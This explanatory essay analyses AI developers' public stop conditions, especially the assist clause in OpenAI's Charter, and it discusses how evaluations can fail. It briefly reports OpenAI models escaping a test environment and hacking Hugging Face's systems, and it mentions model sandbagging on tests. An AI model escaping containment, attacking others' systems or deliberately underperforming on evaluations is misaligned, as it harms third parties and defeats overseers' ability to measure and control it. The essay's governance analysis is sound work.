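# Stated conditions under which AI developers would stop

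## What a stop condition is and how to tell whether it can be tested

A stop condition is a public statement by an AI developer that it will halt, delay or give up some of its work if a described situation arises. In an early example, OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers have since written conditions into their safety policies, and company leaders have added more in interviews and essays. Most of these promises are voluntary. Their wording varies widely and largely determines whether anyone outside the company can tell that the moment to stop has come.

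### How a frontier model comes into being

The promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and the work runs in stages. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with methods such as reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate post-training with tests until the model does what they want.

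A company's own staff are normally the first to use a new model. This internal period lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Less is public about GPT-5, but outside testers had three weeks with it and the internal period may have been longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A company can also keep a model in-house for its whole lifetime, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Inside the company, models often have access to source code, training infrastructure and security controls, and staff may work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters. A promise that covers only public release therefore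 leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

A developer can halt one stage of its work and continue the others. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic set a rule in November 2026 that restricts only one kind of internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

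Which stage of development a company promises to halt matters more than it did a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger pre-training runs. A company could therefore keep a promise to halt pre-training and still release more capable models.

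### The parts of a stop condition

The practice of writing down limits in advance took its present form in 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines these as policies that specify which abilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted each policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, described it more generally in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to do so. He credits the phrase "if-then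 commitments" to an earlier paper. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) proposes six abilities that might warrant such commitments.

A complete stop condition has five parts. The trigger is the situation in which the promise applies. The decider is the person or body that declares that the trigger has occurred. The action is what the developer must then stop or delay. The exit clause lets the developer continue even though the trigger has occurred. The consequence is what happens if the developer breaks the promise.

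Karnofsky's main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper has a precise trigger, which is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He describes the person as having a college education, perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months, and no deep expertise, and he suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The required action is almost as clear. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If it can do neither, it must not release or even keep the model. Karnofsky does not specify in the example who decides or what the penalty is. He discusses enforcement separately and thinks success will probably depend on qualified outside auditors and,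 in time, on regulation.

METR wrote a sample of the remaining part, the exit clause. Under it, a developer might in some scenarios continue building if it saw unacceptable danger in its rivals' work and had tried every other way to prevent that danger. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

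The actions that companies promise also differ in kind:

- A pause halts work that is under way, as OpenAI's did in August 2026.
- A delay postpones the start. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model to January, a wait of at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision, as Business Standard reported.
- A withheld release keeps a finished model from the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small set of cybersecurity partners because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.
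- Help for a rival, as in OpenAI's Charter, goes furthest, because the company would give up its own attempt to be first.

A withheld release is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Delaney and colleagues think that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. Such a company would have a commercial reason to keep its best model internal, but could publicly cite safety instead.

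### Five questions

Whether anyone can test a stop condition comes down to five questions.

1. Can outsiders observe the trigger?
2. Who decides that it has arrived?
3. What exactly must stop?
4. What releases the developer, either through an exit clause or through a rule for restarting?
5. What follows a breach?

Suppose a company pledges, "We will stop if it becomes unsafe." Outsiders cannot observe whether a system is unsafe, and two engineers inside the company might well disagree. The pledge doesn't name who decides, so in practice the chief executive does. "Stop" could mean one training run or the whole business. Without a restart rule, the company could satisfy the wording by halting for an afternoon. Nobody could establish a breach, so the question of a penalty never comes up.

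Real policies are longer than this but often share its faults. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining the risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing a pause, and company executives typically made the final decision. The grades cover only published wording, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

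Here is a more exact pledge, also invented: "Every four weeks during training, an outside institute will test our newest model on the Harbour Test, a set of fifty hacking tasks that it keeps secret, and publish the score. If the model completes twenty or more, we will stop training it within 72 hours and not release it. We will resume when the institute's own attackers have tried for thirty days to get past our safeguards and failed."

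Outsiders can observe this trigger because it is a published number. The institute decides, there is no exit clause, and the restart depends on a test that the company does not mark itself. The conditions for ending OpenAI's pause were looser. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its large run on 28 August 2026, once it had new safety and security requirements in place, which it had set itself.

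The exact pledge still has two gaps. It stops the training and release of only one model, so the company could keep using that model internally or start on another. It also sets no penalty, so if the company ignored the score, the institute could only report it. Law might partly fill the second gap. California's SB 53, a statute on frontier AI, allows fines of up to one million dollars for each violation of a developer's own published policy, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation, and a fine of that size is small compared with the cost of a leading model.

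A pledge can also name a measure without setting a limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He specified neither the first limit nor when it would apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so no model can cross the limit until someone sets it.

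### What precision costs

The Harbour Test would probably become less reliable over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many common evaluations are already outdated or narrow, and others are contaminated, meaning that the model saw the test questions during training. A contaminated model can pass by recalling answers, and the company would then halt over a danger that did not exist. The test could just as easily miss a real danger, because, as Karnofsky points out, a model may seem to lack an ability until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. A score of nineteen in March is therefore a poor guide to what the same model could do in June with better software.

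A developer can also deliberately keep a model's score just below a pass mark. It could end a training run at nineteen tasks and continue with a nominally different model, or make only a feeble effort to draw out the model's best performance. The model may also distort the result by "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming to hide an ability, which Delaney and colleagues list among the ways internal models might misbehave. An outside institute with secret tasks would make it harder for the developer to manipulate the result, but it is less clear that it would catch a model that was sandbagging.

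Tests for a stop condition often measure an easier task than the one testers fear. Karnofsky uses weapons advice as an example. An experiment to settle whether a model helps novices make weapons would give them the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in is possible, but slow and expensive, so most testers use something quicker, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model would make a good one. Developers can deal with this by leaving a buffer, which means acting when the tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. METR described the difficulty with early warnings in 2023. It wrote that good policies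 need tests that catch the signs reliably without constant false alarms, and it was not sure that anyone could build them.

A stop condition may also target the wrong danger. Karnofsky concedes that today's commitments could look irrelevant later, while risks that nobody has studied turn out to matter more. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, and that companies should therefore pause. No developer made that commitment, but the example is some evidence against exact tests, because the loose wording would have caught behaviour that a fixed test for 2020 models might easily have missed.

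Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a policy meant to help a company learn to manage risks it does not yet understand. It does not suit a policy that outsiders are supposed to enforce. A company can partly address this by letting the test change but publishing each change with the reasons for it. Without such a log, observers cannot easily tell whether the company is learning or lowering its standards.

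### Five verdicts

Comparing a stop condition with what happened can lead to one of five verdicts. *Met and acted on* means that the company published the condition, the trigger then occurred, and the company then did what it had promised. An explanation given after the halt does not qualify. *Met and not acted on* means that the trigger occurred and the work continued, which is not always a broken promise because an exit clause may have allowed it.

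*Acted on without a prior condition* means the company stopped although no earlier statement obliged it to. The decision may have been good, but it does little to help outsiders predict what the company will do next time. *Withdrawn before it was met* means the company deleted the promise, or weakened it beyond recognition, when the trigger had not yet occurred.

The last verdict is *impossible to tell*, which applies when the promise is worded too loosely or the facts needed to judge it are private. It reflects the promise and the available evidence, so a company can receive it while behaving well. A promise that fails the first of the five questions will usually get this verdict. If a promise still stands and its trigger has plainly not been met, there is nothing to judge yet.

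## What the assist clause in the OpenAI Charter says

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a legal study of cooperation between AI companies, dates the OpenAI Charter to 9 April 2018. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit research laboratory with no shareholders. According to a timeline that OpenAI published during its court fight with Elon Musk, Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and the organisation announced its first profit-making arm in March 2019. When OpenAI promised to give way to a rival, keeping the promise would have meant giving up its ambition, but no investor would have lost money.

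### Who wanted the clause, and why

OpenAI's founders had worried from the start about who would build AI first. Sam Altman, now the chief executive, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed a more general worry that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

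Suppose two laboratories are each a few months from AGI and would like to spend half a year on testing. Whichever one tests properly may lose to the other, so both are tempted to skip it. If one drops out and lends its people to the other, the remaining laboratory has time to test. This helps only if no third laboratory is close behind and the remaining one uses the time for testing, which is presumably why OpenAI limited the promise to careful projects.

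OpenAI named no author for the Charter, which it described as a strategy refined over two years with comments from many people inside and outside the organisation. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, recorded in private notes that he had argued for a "merge and assist" clause. Under that clause, OpenAI would give its resources to a rival that was closer to building AGI safely. The published wording includes assistance but not a merger.

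The notes also contain the allegation that the clause was Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and that as the deal closed he found Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. This is a secondhand report of Amodei's account, and he now runs a competitor. Microsoft got no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, so a veto would probably have been a term of the investment contract, where readers of the Charter could not see it.

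Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said of the company's mission that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". He was not discussing the assist clause, but the remark fits it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, quotes the remark. In the Charter, OpenAI similarly counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone.

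OpenAI kept the clause when it restructured in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain had listed the commitment as a separate safeguard in their comparison of possible structures, and thought it would lapse without special terms.

### The wording, term by term

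If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to later agreements and gives one example of a trigger.

Applying the assist clause requires a definition of AGI, which the Charter gives as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid, or whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing counts. A forecaster who includes physical work will think a given rival is further from AGI than one who counts only work done at a computer. Rivals may also define AGI differently, so a laboratory could be close to it under one definition and well short of it under another. Google's cloud business, for example, describes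 AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes this definition and notes that such concepts are often ill-defined.

"Value-aligned" could describe the rival's AI, meaning that the system pursues what its makers intend, or the rival organisation, meaning that it shares OpenAI's aims. The second reading fits the grammar better, because the adjective modifies "project". On that reading, the Charter's list of aims, such as benefits for everyone and no undue concentration of power, is the nearest thing to a standard. A government laboratory, or a company that answers mainly to its shareholders, would be a doubtful case. Altman had hoped somebody else would reach AGI before Google, so Google might never have qualified.

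"Safety-conscious" is a weaker requirement than "safe". A project can publish a policy and hire a safety team and still test its models badly. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies that had written safety policies, and all scored low. Depending on how strictly the clause is read, all twelve would pass or perhaps none would.

In 2018, "stop competing" had a fairly plain meaning because OpenAI competed mainly through research. It now sells products to a very large number of people, and it could claim to have complied by ending its work on AGI while still competing for chatbot customers. The promise also covers only "this project", so read literally, it would let OpenAI stop racing one rival and keep racing the others, which is odd for a clause meant to slow a race.

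The phrase "case-by-case agreements" means that OpenAI and the rival would negotiate terms when the time came. Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent. The rival might well refuse, if only because admitting a competitor's engineers is a security risk. OpenAI did not specify whether it would stop competing during the talks or after a refusal. If OpenAI may keep competing until both sides sign, it can delay its obligation to stop by bargaining slowly.

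OpenAI introduced its one example with the words "a typical triggering condition might be", so even the example does not bind it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers this a more basic problem than the fear that OpenAI will move the goalposts, because "no goalposts exist". That is slightly too strong, since the example contains a number and readers can work out what it would require.

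### A better-than-even chance in two years

The Charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means a probability above 50 percent. If a rival has a 30 percent chance of building AGI this year and, should it fail, a 30 percent chance next year, its chance of succeeding within two years is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent, and the trigger is met. If the yearly chance is 25 percent, its chance of succeeding within two years is about 44 percent, and OpenAI may go on competing.

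| Chance in the first year | Chance in the second year, if not yet built | Chance within two years | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% | Yes |
| 27.5% | 27.5% | 47% | No |
| 25% | 25% | 44% | No |
| 20% | 40% | 52% | Yes |

A disagreement of five percentage points about a single year therefore determines whether OpenAI must stop. Two well-informed engineers could easily differ by that much about an event with no precedent, and OpenAI named nobody to settle such a disagreement and chose no method for combining forecasts. Averaging the two engineers' forecasts gives 47 percent, which is too low to require stopping. The last row of the table also shows that someone who expects progress to speed up can think success this year unlikely and still conclude that OpenAI must stop now.

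Better information would narrow the disagreement, but much of it is private, including the rival's unreleased models and unannounced training runs. OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's chance from outside, with a strong commercial interest in a low figure. The outcome would not show whether the estimate was honest, because a rival's failure to build AGI within two years is consistent with a forecast of either 51 or 44 percent.

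### When the rival is close but OpenAI is closer

The number also fits awkwardly with the words "before we do". If a rival has a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 60 percent chance, the rival meets the example trigger, but it is unclear whether it has come close "before" OpenAI.

On one reading, the rival must come close before OpenAI comes close. The promise would then not apply if OpenAI passed 50 percent first, which is likely given that it is ahead. On the other reading, the rival must come close before OpenAI finishes, so the test depends on the rival's chance of finishing first. If each company's chance is spread evenly over the two years and neither affects the other, the rival finishes first in about 38 percent of cases, OpenAI does in about 44 percent, and neither finishes in the remaining 18 percent. Independence is unrealistic, because ideas and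 staff move between laboratories, but the rival's chance of finishing first would probably stay below one half under any assumption that kept OpenAI ahead.

OpenAI could therefore continue under either reading, even if the example trigger had been met. This is a serious gap, because two laboratories that are both likely to succeed within two years are in the kind of race the Charter was supposed to prevent.

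A rival can also be plainly ahead of OpenAI without meeting the example trigger, for instance if it has a 40 percent chance of success within two years and OpenAI has 10 percent. OpenAI could reasonably argue that most such rivals would still be working on the problem two years later, and that it is too early to give up.

Another part of the Charter makes OpenAI less likely to be behind. OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This can sensibly be combined with the assist clause, since a laboratory near the front has staff and computing power that a rival would want, while one far behind could offer little useful help. But staying at the front also adds to the pressure on everybody else and requires money from investors who expect OpenAI to win.

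OpenAI's more recent statements lean towards competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power, and two leading laboratories that joined forces would concentrate it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman's principles of April 2026 mention possible phases of collaboration with other AGI projects, but that is much looser than a promise to stop competing.

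### The five questions

Outsiders cannot observe the trigger, because it is a forecast about a competitor's private work. The decision belongs to the Charter's "we", which in 2018 meant a nonprofit and its board. Since the 2025 restructuring the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a profit-making company, and nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, reports that by October 2026 only two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not also directors of the company. One was Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and had joined the previous month. A vote to help a rival would therefore fall mostly to people who also have duties to the company's investors.

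The clause requires OpenAI to stop "competing", without listing activities or setting a deadline. It has no formal exit provision, but OpenAI hardly needs one because it can conclude that the rival is not value-aligned or that the case is not "typical". The lack of a restart rule could matter more. OpenAI did not specify whether it could resume if, a year after it stopped, the rival dismissed its safety team or the rival's chance of success fell to 20 percent. By then, many OpenAI researchers might be working for the rival.

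OpenAI attached no penalty to a breach of the clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the closest thing to enforcers. 80,000 Hours reported that they can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and must get 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine their monitoring. They could use those meetings to ask whether OpenAI is tracking its rivals' chances of building AGI. But to prove a breach, they would have to show that a rival had met a threshold that OpenAI never defined.

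### Is the vagueness defensible?

The best defence of the clause is that it was a statement of intent, made years before anyone expected to use it. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that the timeline to AGI remained uncertain. In 2018 it could not know which organisation would come close, what kind of system it would have or what help it would need, so an exact test written then might have measured the wrong thing. A loose promise can still be useful because staff can appeal to it in arguments with management and critics can quote it.

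Competition law offers another defence of the clause's vagueness. Hua and Belfield explain that a truly one-sided statement falls outside the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition. But public announcements can count as an agreement if they reduce competitors' uncertainty about a company's future behaviour. The European Commission took that preliminary view of shipping lines that announced price rises in advance. By the same logic, a clause with dates and thresholds would be riskier than a vague one, at least if rivals answered with clauses of their own.

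These arguments justify the loose trigger better than the lack of a procedure. OpenAI could have named a panel, asked it for a forecast every year and promised to publish the result without foreseeing anything about AGI. It has not added such a procedure since, and its website still had the same wording in June 2026, when OpenAI knew far more about its rivals than it had in 2018. The legal defence is also weaker in the United States. Felstead discusses a proposal under which several developers would hire the same outside auditor and pause when it reported a dangerous result. He thinks the arrangement could resemble an unlawful limit on output, but that an independent auditor with objective tests would make it easier to defend. A more precise clause might therefore help OpenAI in an American court.

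### What assisting could mean, and what the law allows

Hua and Belfield divide the ways of carrying out the clause into two groups. In the first, OpenAI works with the leader through joint research, a jointly owned company or a merger. In the second, it has no dealings with the leader and instead slows its own work on advanced AI, dismisses researchers, or moves them to safety or applied research. The second group satisfies "stop competing", but calling it "assisting" is a stretch.

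Direct help could be large or small. OpenAI might lend its engineers to the rival, though it cannot force people to change employer. It might give the rival time on its computing clusters, if its contracts with suppliers permitted that. On a smaller scale, it could test the rival's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and they continued to compete. If such testing counts as assistance, OpenAI could meet the assistance half of its promise with little effort.

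Company law has made it harder for OpenAI to give a rival expensive help. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider interests beyond those of shareholders. Directors could argue that helping a safer rival serves the public. But according to Mint, they also decide how to weigh the competing interests, so this legal form permits such help more clearly than it requires it. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the shares. Other investors, including SoftBank, which completed a $41 billion investment in late 2025, would have strong reason to object if the company gave away its staff or computers.

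Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a company that stops work on its own is unlikely to break it. Felstead thinks the promise to assist changes this, because the rival has to accept the help and the two sides have to agree on terms. A court might see the arrangement as a deal between competitors to limit output, which judges usually condemn without weighing its benefits. A 1993 statute treats joint research projects more leniently, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. OpenAI could ask the Department of Justice for its view beforehand, through a procedure called a business review.

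Hua and Belfield found that, under European law, cooperation is most likely to be unlawful when both companies could have succeeded alone, when they are near the end of development, and when few other serious competitors remain. The clause is meant for almost exactly that situation, since a better-than-even chance of success within two years describes a project near its end. They advise companies to cooperate as early as possible, to move people into safety work instead of closing research down, and to leave some competitors in the field. The last piece of advice conflicts with the clause's purpose, because cooperation that leaves more rivals is legally safer but does less to slow the race. A company can seek an exemption by proving that the benefits outweigh the harm, but it would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, and competition authorities generally start from the view that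 rivalry improves products. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

The legal analyses by Hua and Belfield and by Felstead describe risks, and neither claims that every form of help would be illegal. No court has considered an assist clause. Hua and Belfield wrote before the EU revised its rules on joint research in 2023, so the details of their advice may be out of date.

No other leading AI developer appears to have made a similar promise, so if OpenAI were ahead, apparently no competitor would be committed to stopping and helping it. Hua and Belfield discussed rivals adopting assist clauses only as a hypothetical. They warned OpenAI against lobbying for this, because a shared understanding among competitors could itself break European law. Felstead, writing in 2025 and 2026, still used OpenAI's clause as his only example.

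## Whether the assist clause has ever been triggered

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition in its assist clause. It once discussed joining a rival, but the reasons seem to have had little to do with the clause.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and began looking for a new chief executive. By Monday it was public that the board had approached Anthropic. *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (Palazzolo) relied on one person with direct knowledge of the approach. For *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023), two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and potentially merging the companies, and that he had declined both. OpenAI would not comment.

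Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist and one of the four remaining directors that weekend, gave a fuller account when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* covers the proposed merger in about two pages. He remembered a proposal, on the Saturday or the Sunday, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Helen Toner, another director, told the board about it on a call. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever did not know what these were. The talks lasted "extremely briefly", and he had been very unhappy about the idea.

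The accounts conflict on who started the talks and who wanted them to succeed. Reuters' sources said the board approached Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner contacted Anthropic or the reverse. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, Toner most of all. She publicly denied this after the transcript was released. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and that she disagreed with his recollection that other directors had supported a merger. The same article reports that Sutskever identified Toner as suggesting the merger, which goes further than his testimony. Its guess that investor agreements were the obstacle has no support in his answers.

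Both witnesses have an interest in how the episode looks, and Sutskever was recalling events from almost two years earlier. The safest conclusion is that the two companies held at least one call about combining, and that no deal followed.

### Whether anyone invoked the Charter

Nobody is on record as citing the assist clause that weekend. Reuters' sources did not mention it, and neither Sutskever nor OpenAI's lawyer, who was questioning him, brought up the Charter in the testimony about the merger. When asked why he opposed the merger, Sutskever said he just didn't want it. If the directors had been debating the clause, one would expect him to have objected that Anthropic was too far from AGI, but he did not.

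The timing also suggests that the board was not acting on the assist clause. A board that believed Anthropic was about to build AGI would have had reason to call before it dismissed its own chief executive. OpenAI's board called one or two days after the dismissal, and that Sunday it gave the job to Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. The leadership crisis is enough to explain the approach.

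Still, the merger would have looked much like an application of the assist clause. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, so OpenAI could easily have argued that Anthropic was "safety-conscious." The Information noted when the deposition became public that a merger might also have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI, and according to his own reported notes, he had originally wanted a "merge and assist" promise. If the merger had gone through, OpenAI could have said it was following the Charter, and outsiders would have had trouble proving otherwise.

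The closest anyone came to the Charter's reasoning was in an exchange about OpenAI's survival. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but was sure that those did not exist in 2023. The Charter gives Toner some support, since OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build beneficial AGI. But destroying a company does not help any particular developer, and the assist clause requires a specific rival that is close to success.

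The 2023 episode also exposed a practical weakness in the promise, because a board can give a rival much less help if its engineers won't cooperate. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had threatened to quit, and Altman had agreed to join Microsoft with other key staff. Later that week the board, despite its formal control of OpenAI, agreed to resign and reinstate him. The staff were protesting against his dismissal, and there is no sign that the merger influenced them.

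### The argument that the condition is already met

In 2026 critics argued that the Charter now obliged OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic and start helping it. They pointed out that the leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, that Anthropic's models beat OpenAI's in some public rankings, and that Anthropic is a safety-conscious project if any company is.

The argument is better than it sounds, because it mostly uses the companies' own statements. Its weakest step is inferring from "AGI is near" that a particular rival is near. The Charter's example, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, concerns one project. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds AGI in that time, and that only three laboratories could do it, each with the same chance. Each laboratory's chance is then only 26 percent if their successes are independent,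 but 60 percent if all three would succeed or fail together.

| Chance that at least one of three equal laboratories succeeds within two years | Each one's chance if independent | Each one's chance if they succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | 60% |
| 75% | 37% | 75% |
| 90% | 54% | 90% |

The laboratories use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so the right-hand column is probably more accurate than the middle one. A confident forecast from an industry leader can therefore support the critics' case, but only with an assumption about how closely the laboratories' chances of success are linked, which the leaders rarely state. The leaders may also be using a looser definition of AGI than the Charter's, and they have a reason to impress investors. Other forecasts of AGI range from a few years to several decades, and anyone who accepts one of the later forecasts will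 think that no rival is close to triggering the clause.

Rankings are also weak evidence, because they compare only models that the public or selected testers can use, on tasks already written down. The clause is about who will build AGI, which would have to do far more kinds of work. A company can top a ranking for a month because it released its model first, while a competitor uses a stronger one internally. If OpenAI is privately ahead, it can say that no rival has come close to AGI "before we do", and only its own staff could check.

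A large and lasting lead for Anthropic across many kinds of work would be harder to dismiss. It would make Anthropic more likely to reach AGI first, but AGI could still be two years away or ten.

The remaining question is whether Anthropic can be described as safety-conscious. In September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment here means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the remark and connects his fears to the escape of OpenAI's own agents and the attack on Hugging Face.

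OpenAI could use Pachocki's view to argue that Anthropic does not qualify. That argument would be weak, because a laboratory can be safety-conscious without having solved the problem. If the clause required a solution, no project could have qualified in September 2026, and the promise would have been empty.

His remark does raise the question of what assistance should achieve. If no laboratory can safely go on at full speed, sending OpenAI's engineers to help the leader go faster might make things worse. The clause would better serve its purpose if OpenAI dropped out and the leader used the extra time to slow down. OpenAI could ask for that slowdown in the case-by-case agreement but could not impose it.

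Some readers would prefer to apply the clause according to its purpose, without forecasts. OpenAI wrote it to prevent a race, so under this reading OpenAI would stop competing when it would otherwise start racing. One advantage is that OpenAI knows its own decisions much better than it knows a rival's chances. But this test is not in the wording, and a company rarely announces that it has begun to race, since its managers would more likely describe the decision as keeping up.

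### Who could have decided

No one is responsible for ruling on whether the assist clause has been triggered. OpenAI did once agree to let outsiders judge a related question that had financial consequences. Under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

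Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the history of these terms on his blog, considers the arrangement to have ended on 27 April 2026, when the companies amended their agreement. In February they had described the AGI definition and the process for applying it as unchanged. OpenAI (2026) announced the amendment as a way to simplify the partnership and give both companies flexibility and certainty.

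Even if the panel had survived, it would not have settled the critics' argument. Its task was to confirm that OpenAI had built AGI, whereas the assist clause requires an estimate of how close another project is to building it. But OpenAI accepted outside judges for its contract with Microsoft and has never appointed any for its promise to the public, which undercuts the excuse that AGI is too vague a concept for outsiders to judge.

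### New principles and an old Charter

On 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment, OpenAI published five principles under its chief executive's name: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not include the assist clause, and it does not mention the Charter or a competitive race.

He does warn against a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That could count against the clause, since OpenAI joining the leading rival would leave fewer companies in control. But he also writes that no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone. He says OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems before OpenAI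 proceeds further.

This passage comes closest to a stop condition in the new principles. It is broader than the assist clause in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, which the clause probably doesn't cover. It is weaker in most other ways. Altman wrote "we expect", where OpenAI had written "we commit" in 2018. He did not say what problem would be serious enough to require waiting, or who would decide when it was solved. OpenAI would also only have to pause, not stop competing.

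Under adaptability, Altman writes that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more, for example by trading some user empowerment for more resilience. The Decoder read this as explicitly reserving the right to change course. But Altman added the condition that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change.

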